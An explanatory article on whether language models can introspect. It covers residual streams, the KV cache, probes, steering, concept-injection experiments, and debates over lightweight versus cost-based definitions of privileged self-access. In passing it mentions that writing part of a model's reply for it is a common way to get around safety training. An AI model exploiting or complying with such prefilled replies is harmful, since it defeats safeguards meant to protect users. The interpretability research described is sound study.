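# Privileged self-access in AI systems and the reading of weights and activations from outside

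## Weights, activations and what a model can say about itself

People know some of their own mental states in a way that nobody else does. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal states, gives the example of hunger. A hungry person can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by what the person says and does.

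A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces sentences about itself, such as a statement that it is unsure of an answer or a description of the steps it used to do a sum. But whoever runs the model can inspect every number in it. It is therefore unclear what information a model could have about itself that an outsider could not get. Answering that question first requires an account of what those numbers are and how the model uses them to produce sentences.

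### From a prompt to the next word

A language model's weights are the numbers that training fixes. They determine what the model computes and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they differ with every input.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, here about ten of them. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which has two steps. An attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "is" can come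 to depend on "Dallas". Then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately, and often supplies stored facts.

Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, then the layer computes

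h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on to the next layer. The running total is the residual stream, and it is where most attempts to read a model begin. To give an idea of size, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in the residual stream. In a model of that size a ten-token prompt leaves about 1.3 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

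Attention only looks backwards, so the last token is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole prompt. The model makes its prediction from there. It multiplies that last vector by a table of weights with one row for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and gets one score per candidate. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With z for a token's score, the probability of token i is

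p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

The program can then always take the most likely token, or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to these probabilities. The program divides the scores by a setting called temperature before the softmax, and a high temperature raises the probability of unlikely tokens. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through the arithmetic in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for non-specialists.

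In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues found activations that represent Texas partway through the model's layers, although the word "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt. Activity for "Dallas" raised the activity for Texas, which combined with activity for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". There was also a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Training adjusts the weights over an enormous quantity of text until the model predicts the next token well. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, and developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. The same paper illustrates the difference with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with no chat format around them, the model continues with "Pickleball", a plausible guess about an unknown name. Asked the same thing as an assistant, it outputs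 an apology, writing that it "cannot confidently state" which sport Batkin plays.

### What the operator can read, repeat and change

Whoever runs a model can copy all of its weights and activations exactly. Interpreting them is harder because the numbers have no labels, and researchers have developed several tools to help.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it.

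A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction in activation space that tends to represent one concept. Researchers find these directions by training a second network to reconstruct each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations during a run to change what the model represents or does. If adding the direction for a concept pushes the output towards that concept, the direction has some causal effect on the output, which a probe alone cannot establish.

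Some groups also train an activation decoder, a model that puts another model's activations into words.

Lindsey and colleagues used features from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to test their account of the Dallas prompt. They ran a matching prompt about Oakland and noted which features stood for California. When they reran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones switched on, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step was real, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" should not have responded this way. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. So the operator can read all the numbers but understands them only in part, and much of the dispute over machine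 self-knowledge depends on that gap.

The operator can also run the same input again and reproduce the output, even when the model samples, because the random draws come from a program whose state can be fixed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing this state, along with the weights, the input, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment, makes the output deterministic.

A model's output can depend on the numerical environment in which it runs. Commercial services process many requests together in a batch, and computers round the results of additions, so the order of a sum can alter its last digits. That order depends on the other requests in the batch. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) kept one request fixed while varying the others, and under ordinary batching the fixed request gave the same output in only about 53 per cent of comparisons. On one type of chip, the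 output changed between runs even without a batch. A single score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, two candidate tokens changed places, and everything after that point was different. Fixing the shape of the computation and excluding the unstable routines made the outputs match to the last bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model but lost roughly 61.5 per cent of its throughput. An "outsider" may therefore be someone who controls the hardware and can get exact repetition by accepting lower throughput, or a customer who reaches the model over the internet and usually can neither arrange exact repetition nor see the activations.

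### How this differs from a person

No existing instrument can copy the full state of a living human brain, and nobody can replay a person's conversation with one thought changed. Other people infer what someone is thinking from their words, expressions and conduct, and on many matters they have to take the person's word for it. Such reports can be wrong. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who reported in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. Even so, a person can tell that they are hungry in a way that others can't.

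An outsider seems at first to have every advantage over a language model in learning about the model's internals. When the model generates a sentence about itself, it can draw on the text so far and, through attention, on activations from earlier tokens. The operator also has a list of the weights. The model computes with them but has no such list to read, much as a person thinks with their synapses without having a list of them.

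However, the activations are already part of the computation that produces the self-report, while an outsider has to extract them and work out what they represent. Whether this amounts to privileged access depends on the definition, and authors disagree about how much the outsider may see and how much computation they may use.

### Built-in access and trained self-report

Machine self-knowledge can mean two quite different things. In one sense, a system has self-knowledge if it is built so that its own states reach its reports. An early example is MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s that reasoned with explicit rules. Its explanation component could show a doctor the rule that the program had just applied. Some programming languages have a similar feature called reflection. Singh and colleagues use it to distinguish ordinary programs, which use the values in their memory, from reflective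 programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A language model always uses its activations, but that does not settle whether it represents them as its own states.

A model can be trained to produce sentences about itself without checking its internal state. A developer can fine-tune it on examples until it reliably names the company that made it, and could just as easily fine-tune it to name a competitor instead.

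Built-in access and trained reports overlap in practice. No engineer writes an explanation component into a language model, so any path from its states to its reports has to arise in training. A developer may even train for such a path deliberately. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), for example, fine-tunes models on questions about their own internal workings. A report reflects built-in access, rather than just a trained sentence, if it depends on the state it describes. Researchers can test this by changing the state and checking whether the report changes to match.

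A system may pass the test without doing what people mean by introspection. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. The rule would be reliable and the state would cause the report, but one would hardly say that the system was monitoring itself.

### One sentence, two origins

Suppose a model answers a trivia question and adds, "I am unsure of this answer."

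The sentence could be a learned phrase. Human writing is full of hedges, and they cluster around certain topics and kinds of question, so a model that predicts text well will produce them in the usual places. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence that the confidence scores models state can come from imitating the language of their training text. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested the wording of hedges with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They asked for several further answers to each question and counted how often these contradicted the original, which gave them an estimate of the model's underlying confidence from 0 to 1. They then worked out the confidence level that went with each phrase, such as "I think". These levels were fairly steady within one set of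 questions, where the level worked out from some answers differed from the estimated confidence behind others by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When the levels were applied to a different set of questions, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. Models tended to rank the phrases in a similar order from task to task, but for several models much of that agreement disappeared when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. It seems that the presence of a hedge carries some information about the model's state, but the choice of hedge carries rather little.

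The same sentence could also come from a state inside the model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence in words. Steering the activations at the line break just after the answer moved the later rating up or down, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Attention covers only earlier text, so those activations could not reflect the request for a rating, which came later. At the point just before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the model had formed an assessment early and retrieved it later. When they took the line-break activations from a question with a low rating and put them into a run with a high one, the rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The stored state also predicted the ratings better than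 the probabilities of the answer's tokens did on their own, so the ratings were not based only on how likely those tokens had been.

These findings are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a rating from a fixed list, while Liu and Cohan let the models choose their own hedges. A model may well have a usable state of confidence and still express it poorly in words.

The apology in the Batkin example had more than one origin. Fine-tuning supplied its wording, but Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of "can't answer" features triggered it. These features are active by default for questions in the chat format, and "known answer" features suppress them when the model recognises a name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random. So the apology did depend on an internal state, though not quite the one it describes,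 because it tracked, at least in part, whether a name was familiar. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to activate some of the "known answer" features and weaken the refusal, even though the model did not have the answer.

Outsiders found all this by reading and altering activations. A self-report can therefore rest on a real internal state and still give the operator no information that they could not have found directly. The main positions divide over this point. One holds that a model can have real access to its own states, by a route not equally open to outsiders. Sceptics reply that a model's self-reports are learned descriptions, which another system given the same text could produce just as well. A third position, which does not require settling that argument, is that reading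 a model's weights and activations from outside is a better way to learn what is going on in it than asking it.

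## The case that a model can know itself in ways no outsider can

Some researchers hold that a language model's statements about itself can draw on internal states that never appear in the text. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can access facts about its own behaviour that another model cannot. People who hold this view don't claim that the access is dependable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments that support the view but describes failures of introspection as the norm.

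### How earlier states reach later ones

The argument starts from the transformer, the design of attention and MLP layers behind most current language models, and in particular from how attention retrieves information. At every layer, the model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it compares that token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens. A softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and the model adds up the values in those proportions. With q, k and v for the three vectors and d for the length of a key, the token at position t receives

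Σ a(t,s) v(s), where a(t,s) = exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(r)/√d),

with s and r running over all positions up to t. Each layer contains many such units, called attention heads, which work side by side.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the program stores them in a key-value (KV) cache, which *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes as holding the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer. The model computes these keys and values from the residual stream, so they can carry whatever it had computed by that point. For example, if a user follows the Dallas prompt with another question, attention can retrieve information about Texas from the cache, even though the word "Texas" never appears in the conversation.

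Information can move up through the layers and forward through the store in any order. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) uses the online writer Janus's count of the possible routes, which is C(m+n, n) for moving m tokens forward and n layers up. Even ten tokens and ten layers give 184,756 routes. The count refutes the claim that the architecture rules out introspection, but it doesn't show what a model actually sends along those routes.

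The store saves time without adding information. If the program deleted it, the model would compute the same keys and values again from the same text, and an operator who replays the run can also recover them. An accurate report may also be based on the text alone. To test whether a report draws on the stored states, researchers therefore have to change those states and leave the text as it is, as Kumaran and colleagues did with confidence ratings.

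Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. While the model processed the first turn of a conversation with fixed wording, they steered its middle layers towards a concept such as "death". They then removed the steering and asked whether the model detected an injected thought, so any trace of the concept had to come from the key-value store. When they asked only the question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also explained the key-value store and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

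Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, traced part of the mechanism. They gave three smaller models a prompt with ten labelled tokens, altered the activations at one of them and asked which one it was. The models answered correctly 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, against 10 per cent for guessing, though the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in a calibration round. In each model, much of this ability depended on one or two attention heads, which attended from the last token of the prompt to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected that attention to a different candidate, the models most often named the new position.

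Lindsey found signs that some models consult their earlier internal states to judge whether they meant to say something. He asked Claude Opus 4.1 which word a sentence brought to mind, forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the forced reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. Adding the vector after the forced reply had no similar effect, so the answer seems to depend on what the model had represented beforehand. Lindsey suggests that such a check could help a model notice when a user has written part of its reply, a common way of getting around safety training.

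### What stays out of reach

A model cannot look up its own weights. In some runs, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told the model in the prompt that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. The model did about as well as when they correctly described a change to its activations, which suggests that it could not tell which kind of change they had made.

The sampling temperature is even less accessible to the model, because the program applies it after the last layer and the setting is not among the activations. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four commercial models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature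 than at judging another model's.

Depth also limits what a model can use from its earlier processing, because attention connects tokens only at the same layer. Layer 20 can use what earlier tokens represented on entering layer 20, but not what they represented at layer 40. Results from deep layers reach the shallow layers of later tokens only through the chosen token, which the model takes as its next input. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) points out that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits of information. The vector from which the model computes that token contains thousands of numbers.

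When a conclusion forms late, the model therefore has few layers left in which to register it and put it into words. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' 64-layer model, the injection took place in layers 21 to 42, but signs of detection emerged only at about layer 48. They peaked around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The same limit affects ordinary reasoning. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on two-step questions in which feeding a late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 per cent of the failures.

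A model can get around the limit by writing down its intermediate conclusions, because the words pass through every layer again. But anyone can then read those conclusions, so the model's access to them is no longer privileged.

### Self-simulation

A model might also learn about itself without retrieving any past state. Binder and colleagues suggest that it can compute what it would answer and then extract a property of that answer before producing any output. In their example, a model is asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount". The earlier layers would compute the response, "Fuji", and later layers would extract the "u". The simulation uses the same weights as the real answer, so the result is specific to that model. A model that would answer "Everest" would get "v" instead.

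A model might simulate several of its possible answers at once. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict a 70 per cent chance that the second character of its answer is "a". Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on their own behaviour predicted such distributions more accurately than other models trained on the same data.

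Self-simulation has to happen in one pass through the layers, so it should fail when the answer is long. Models asked to predict the main character of a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review, did no better than always guessing the most common answer. This fits the proposed mechanism, but Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models, and they present the idea as speculation.

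In a related result, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to give one of 50 arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its reply. The model could then answer "What will my first word likely be?", a question absent from its training. However, it may simply have learned to produce each question's label whenever that question's wording appeared. Binder and colleagues guard against this by asking for a property of the answer instead of the answer itself.

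Lindsey would call all this self-modelling or self-simulation and keep the word "introspection" for access to internal states. The distinction also matters in practice. An operator who wants to know what a model would answer can just run it, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, so self-simulation gives the model an advantage only over outsiders who cannot run it.

### Li's case for introspective interpretability

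Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) builds a research programme on this view. She proposes training models to describe their own workings accurately, so that users can question them directly instead of relying on specialists with separate tools. In her example, a doctor might want to ask a medical model what led it to diagnose acid reflux, but current models' explanations may not match the process that produced the answer.

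Li's definition of an introspective model has three parts, including self-consistency and causality. Self-consistency means that the model describes itself accurately. If a medical model tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests, it should report that the suggestion influenced it. Causality means that changing the model's behaviour changes its description of itself, and vice versa. Training the model to resist suggestions should change what it reports, and training it to state that it relies only on clinical evidence should make it resist suggestions. Li concedes that nobody may be able to guarantee this for every kind of change.

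Privileged access is a comparison with a rival. Write C(A, B) for how well A's explanations fit B, including when B changes. A model M1 has privileged access if

C(M1, M1) > C(M2, M1)

for another model M2 with equivalent resources for training and use, and with access to M1's inputs and outputs. This condition is meant to exclude a model that merely simulates itself and comments on the result, because M2 could run M1 and do the same.

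The definition is less clear about an outsider who reads activations. The formal condition gives M2 only inputs and outputs, but later in the essay Li writes that an introspective model has to beat outside methods of the same scale, and her examples include sparse autoencoders, which read activations. That is a much harder test, and a model that meets the formal condition could still fail it.

She expects models to pass mainly because a model already works in its own representations. The layers that produce its sentences have learned to use the vectors that the sentences would describe. An outside explainer has to learn how those vectors correspond to its own before it can describe them. Tirosh and colleagues ran into a version of this problem while training one model on signals from another. Different models' internal vectors don't share coordinates, and another model's vectors proved harder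 to predict in early trials, so the researchers used its next-token probabilities instead.

The argument is persuasive when the explainer is an unrelated model, but weaker when it is a copy of the target. An operator can initialize the explainer with the target's own weights, which gives it the same representations from the start. Li places such explainers partway between outside and introspective methods, and regards their success as drawing on some privileged access. But it is odd to count a copy that the operator controls as an insider. If the copy explains the target as well as the target explains itself, the benefit comes from shared weights, which an outsider can also have.

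Li expects that a model that does not have to learn the correspondence will need fewer examples. She cites early results with colleagues in which models explained their own computations better than other models did, especially when training data were scarce. She also hopes that models will combine skills to answer kinds of questions about themselves that were not in their training. Users could ask for an explanation in the chat window they already use, at whatever level of detail they want, and then tell the model to stop relying on a factor such as the patient's gender. She grants that developers could build a similar interface on top of outside tools, but users might then get conflicting accounts from the chatbot and the tool.

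So far only the first of these gains has much evidence behind it. The essay *skepticism about introspection in llms* accepts that developers could train models to introspect, but questions whether the ability would generalize. Each attention head extracts particular information, so heads that serve one introspective task need not serve another. If developers trained a model to count the places where someone has duplicated its internal state, the essay argues, there would be no reason to expect it to do well at other introspective tasks.

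Li herself lists many difficulties. Training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour, which would make the original explanations out of date and require new ones. Many training examples need no introspection; for example, anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of". Explanation training might also harm the model's general abilities. Nobody knows how useful the explanations would be to ordinary users, or what happens inside a model when it introspects. Li still expects to need outside methods, because they supply the correct answers for training and a way to check the results.

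### Designs that add self-access

Engineers have built several transformers that remove the depth limit. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Feedback Transformer, in which even the lowest layer can draw on the highest-level representations of earlier tokens. Small, shallow versions did much better than comparable transformers, but training is slow because the design has to process training text one token at a time.

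Newer designs avoid most of that overhead. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), every layer reads the outputs of deeper layers at the previous token. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on 17 benchmarks from 45.1 to 47.0 per cent, with about 1.1 per cent more computation when generating text. When only one layer was fed back, a deep intermediate layer worked better than the last. The intermediate layers evidently hold useful results that the final layer does not pass on.

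LIFT, a design by Tirosh and colleagues, feeds the model's probabilities for its 1,024 most likely next tokens back into the model. On a puzzle that requires tracking a sequence of rearrangements, a two-layer LIFT model solved every 12-step case. An ordinary two-layer transformer did no better than chance, even with eight times the training. The fed-back probabilities include the alternatives that sampling would otherwise discard, which seems to be the information a model would need to report its own uncertainty. But Tirosh and colleagues, like Xiong and colleagues, aimed to improve prediction and reasoning, and measured those instead of self-report.

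Looped transformers pass each token through the same layers several times. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) hoped that this repetition would work as a form of introspection, and tested self-report in Ouro, a family of looped models. With more loops, Ouro became better at judging in words whether an answer was correct or safe. The gap between its judgements and those of probes narrowed, but partly because the probes got worse. Ouro also recognised injected concepts mainly when they were injected in the final loop.

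Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that Ouro rebuilds its content in every loop, which may explain why earlier injections have so little effect. They compared it with Huginn, another looped model, and a standard 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only Ouro could put injected concepts into words. Huginn failed in all 97 attempts, although it could nearly always express content it had computed itself. Wang and Reid link the difference to training, because Ouro's developers trained it to produce a readable prediction at the end of every loop and Huginn's did not. The two models differ in other ways, but the result counts against the idea that recurrence alone is enough for a model to report injected concepts.

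A more direct approach is to add a module that only monitors the rest of the system. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) tested this in small artificial agents, not language models. As add-ons, the modules learned to make predictions about the agent, but the agent did not learn to use those predictions. Feeding the modules' output directly into the agent's choice of action worked better than the add-on version, but not significantly better than no self-monitoring (p = 0.67). In one condition, an agent with extra capacity instead of the monitoring modules scored higher still.

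## The case that self-reports rest on inferences anyone could make

Sceptics about machine self-knowledge claim that a model's self-reports, whether right or wrong, rest on general knowledge and on text that an outsider could read just as well. Two psychologists made a similar claim about people in 1977. They tested it by comparing people's self-reports with the judgments of outside observers, and researchers have since applied the same test to machines.

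### Subjects and observers

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised word pairs and then did a word association task that included naming a detergent. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. In another study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason.

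Errors like these show that people can be mistaken about why they acted. They don't show where the explanations come from, since people might introspect but do so inaccurately. Nisbett and Wilson therefore put the same question to observers who had only read descriptions of the experiments.

The most detailed comparison comes from a study by Nisbett and Bellows, which the same paper reports. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Because different readers saw different details, the researchers could calculate how much each detail had actually affected the ratings. Observers who had never seen the file guessed the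 effects from one-line summaries. The correlations were as follows, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' explanations agreed closely with observers' guesses and hardly at all with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had applied the same common theories about what sways people. For intelligence, the readers were almost exactly right, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. An accurate report is therefore not enough to show that someone has introspected. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a report as awareness only if it is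 more accurate than observers' guesses from a general description.

The test is weaker when both sides are right. A subject may know by introspection what an observer works out from common sense, and their scores will look the same. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), an early critique, argued that tests are confounded when they rely on the similarity of subjects and observers. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accepted that people have private knowledge of their current sensations and of what they are attending to, so the example of hunger still holds. Their doubts were about the processes that lead from such things to a judgement.

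More recent evidence indicates that people can pass Nisbett and Wilson's test for some decisions, at least when researchers have told them beforehand to pay attention to how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants made a series of choices, such as between homes to rent, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. Observers saw the same choices and, unlike the participants, earned a bonus for accuracy. Even so, the participants' reports explained twice as much of the variance in the estimated weights as the observers' reports did in one study, and five times as much in another.

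### What training rewards

A language model has its own stock of common theories, because its training text contains countless descriptions of human thought and many of AI. Pre-training scores the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to lower that score. If a diary contains the sentence "I felt nervous", the model gets a low score by giving "nervous" a high probability, whether or not the sentence is true of the model. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) cites the philosopher Robert Long, who argued in 2023 that developers train models to reproduce text from sources such as the internet, not to make accurate statements about themselves.

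In later training, a model can also learn from examples how to speak as an assistant. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tracked the self-descriptions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through 66 checkpoints of pre-training and, for OLMo 2, three later stages. The stock phrasing chatbots use to deny having a mind was almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the small, curated set of example dialogues that OLMo 2 learned from afterwards. Fine-tuning on those dialogues made first-person talk as an AI the default, and a further stage, which trains the model towards preferred answers, suppressed the other affirmations. Šekrst found no sign that the resulting reports depended on the model's state, and concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. If self-descriptions arise this way, many of them should fit almost any chatbot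 equally well.

The argument from training is incomplete, though, because training can produce abilities that nobody set out to reward. *Me, Myself, and π* reports that introspective abilities emerge from standard training without explicit supervision. Long himself counted models' ability to represent their own uncertainty as a rudimentary form of introspection, and the stored confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma fits that description. So the facts about training are a reason to distrust a self-report only until someone has tested it.

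Singh and colleagues ran such a test on an earlier claim of introspection. Other researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and found that it could label new sentences. This seemed to require knowledge of its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' token vectors from before the first layer. When the labels came from the main direction of variation in the activations, these classifiers matched or beat the model, much as the predictions of Nisbett and Wilson's observers had matched the subjects' own reports. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always choosing the more common label.

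### The lightweight definition

Whether failures like this count against introspection depends on what the word means. Comșa and Shanahan call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this conception lightweight because it does not rely on the disputed idea that a mind is immediately present to itself. It also does not require privileged access.

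Comșa and Shanahan have a decent reason to leave privileged access out of their definition of introspection. On some theories, people understand their own minds with the same tools they use to understand other people's. If those theories are right, a definition that required privileged access would set a standard for models that people don't meet. Comșa and Shanahan also separate introspection from consciousness, so they write about "internal states" instead of mental ones.

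The definition still rules some reports out. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. It was most plausibly imitating the way human writers talk about their work, so Comșa and Shanahan reject the case.

Comșa and Shanahan accept a second case, which involves the sampling temperature. They asked the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", noted that this was simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Both reports were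 accurate and had the right kind of cause, since the temperature affected the style of the sentence and the style led to the answer. When they asked only for an estimate, without a sentence, the model usually failed to recognise that it had a temperature.

They use these examples to clarify a concept and did not measure how often the model was right. They also point out that a model could do the same reasoning in a hidden monologue, in which case the user would see only the conclusion.

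### The cost-based definition

Song and colleagues reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person reads it and answers correctly. Because the answer is accurate and the fever caused it, by way of the thermometer, the lightweight definition would count it as introspection. Few people would call it that, since the experimenter could have read the same number.

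They also object on practical grounds. Introspection would be valuable in an AI system because the operator could ask the model instead of relying on an outside evaluator. If the model reaches its answer by a method the evaluator could use just as well, the operator gains nothing by asking. A hidden monologue doesn't change this, because the evaluator could still prompt the model for a sentence and judge it.

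On their definition, introspection is any process that yields information about an AI's internal states more reliably than every process of equal or lower computational cost that is open to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. With R for reliability, M for the model's process and T for any process open to the third party, the condition is

R(M) > R(T) for every T with cost(T) ≤ cost(M).

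The process only has to be better than the alternatives, not perfect. Cost here means the amount of computation, so using a slow computer does not disadvantage either side.

A small case with invented numbers shows how the two definitions come apart. An operator sets a model's temperature to low or high with equal probability and asks for a sentence. At high temperature 80 per cent of the sentences are odd, and at low temperature 20 per cent are. The model rereads its sentence and answers "high" if it is odd and "low" otherwise. It is right with probability

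0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.

Changing the temperature from low to high raises the chance that the model answers "high" from 20 to 80 per cent. The temperature therefore influences the report, and the correct reports pass the lightweight definition. Suppose a second model of the same size reads the same sentence and applies the same rule. It is also right 80 per cent of the time and uses no more computation. Because the first model is no more accurate than the second, it fails the cost-based definition. It would pass if it could use some internal trace of the setting to reach, say, 95 per cent, and no outsider could match that with the same amount of computation.

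Song and colleagues say that a model would be introspecting if an outsider needed a computationally intensive probe to learn the same thing. This condition is harder to apply when the outsider can see activations, because many probes need little computation. A probe that reads a single vector of 4,096 numbers needs about 4,096 multiplications, whereas the model has to run at least one more token through all its layers to answer, which takes billions of operations in a model of that size. If the outsider can take the vector from a run already under way, a probe as accurate as the model's report needs less computation than the report. The report may need less if the probe's total also includes training it or running the model separately.

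*In-Context Neurofeedback* builds on Song and colleagues but avoids this problem. It defines a model's access to a quantity as strictly privileged if the model can access the quantity because its internal states encode it, and someone who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. Access can meet this definition even if an operator could read the state with a probe that takes little compute. The same state could therefore be privileged on this definition but not on the one based on compute.

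Lindsey, whose experiments support the view that models have some introspective awareness, finds the cost-based definition more compelling than the lightweight one. When he tested whether models notice injected concepts, he counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because after that anyone could have inferred the injection from the text.

### The temperature studies

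Song and colleagues tested four models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. In the first study they adapted Comșa and Shanahan's prompt to ask for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or one with no adjective specified, and the subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from a video game. They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 sentences per model.

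The models' reports followed the style the prompt asked for ("high" after crazy sentences, "low" after factual ones), regardless of the actual temperature setting. The subject had a smaller effect, but three of the four models answered "high" more often for fictional creatures than for elephants. So one word in the prompt can outweigh even the causal link that Comșa and Shanahan describe.

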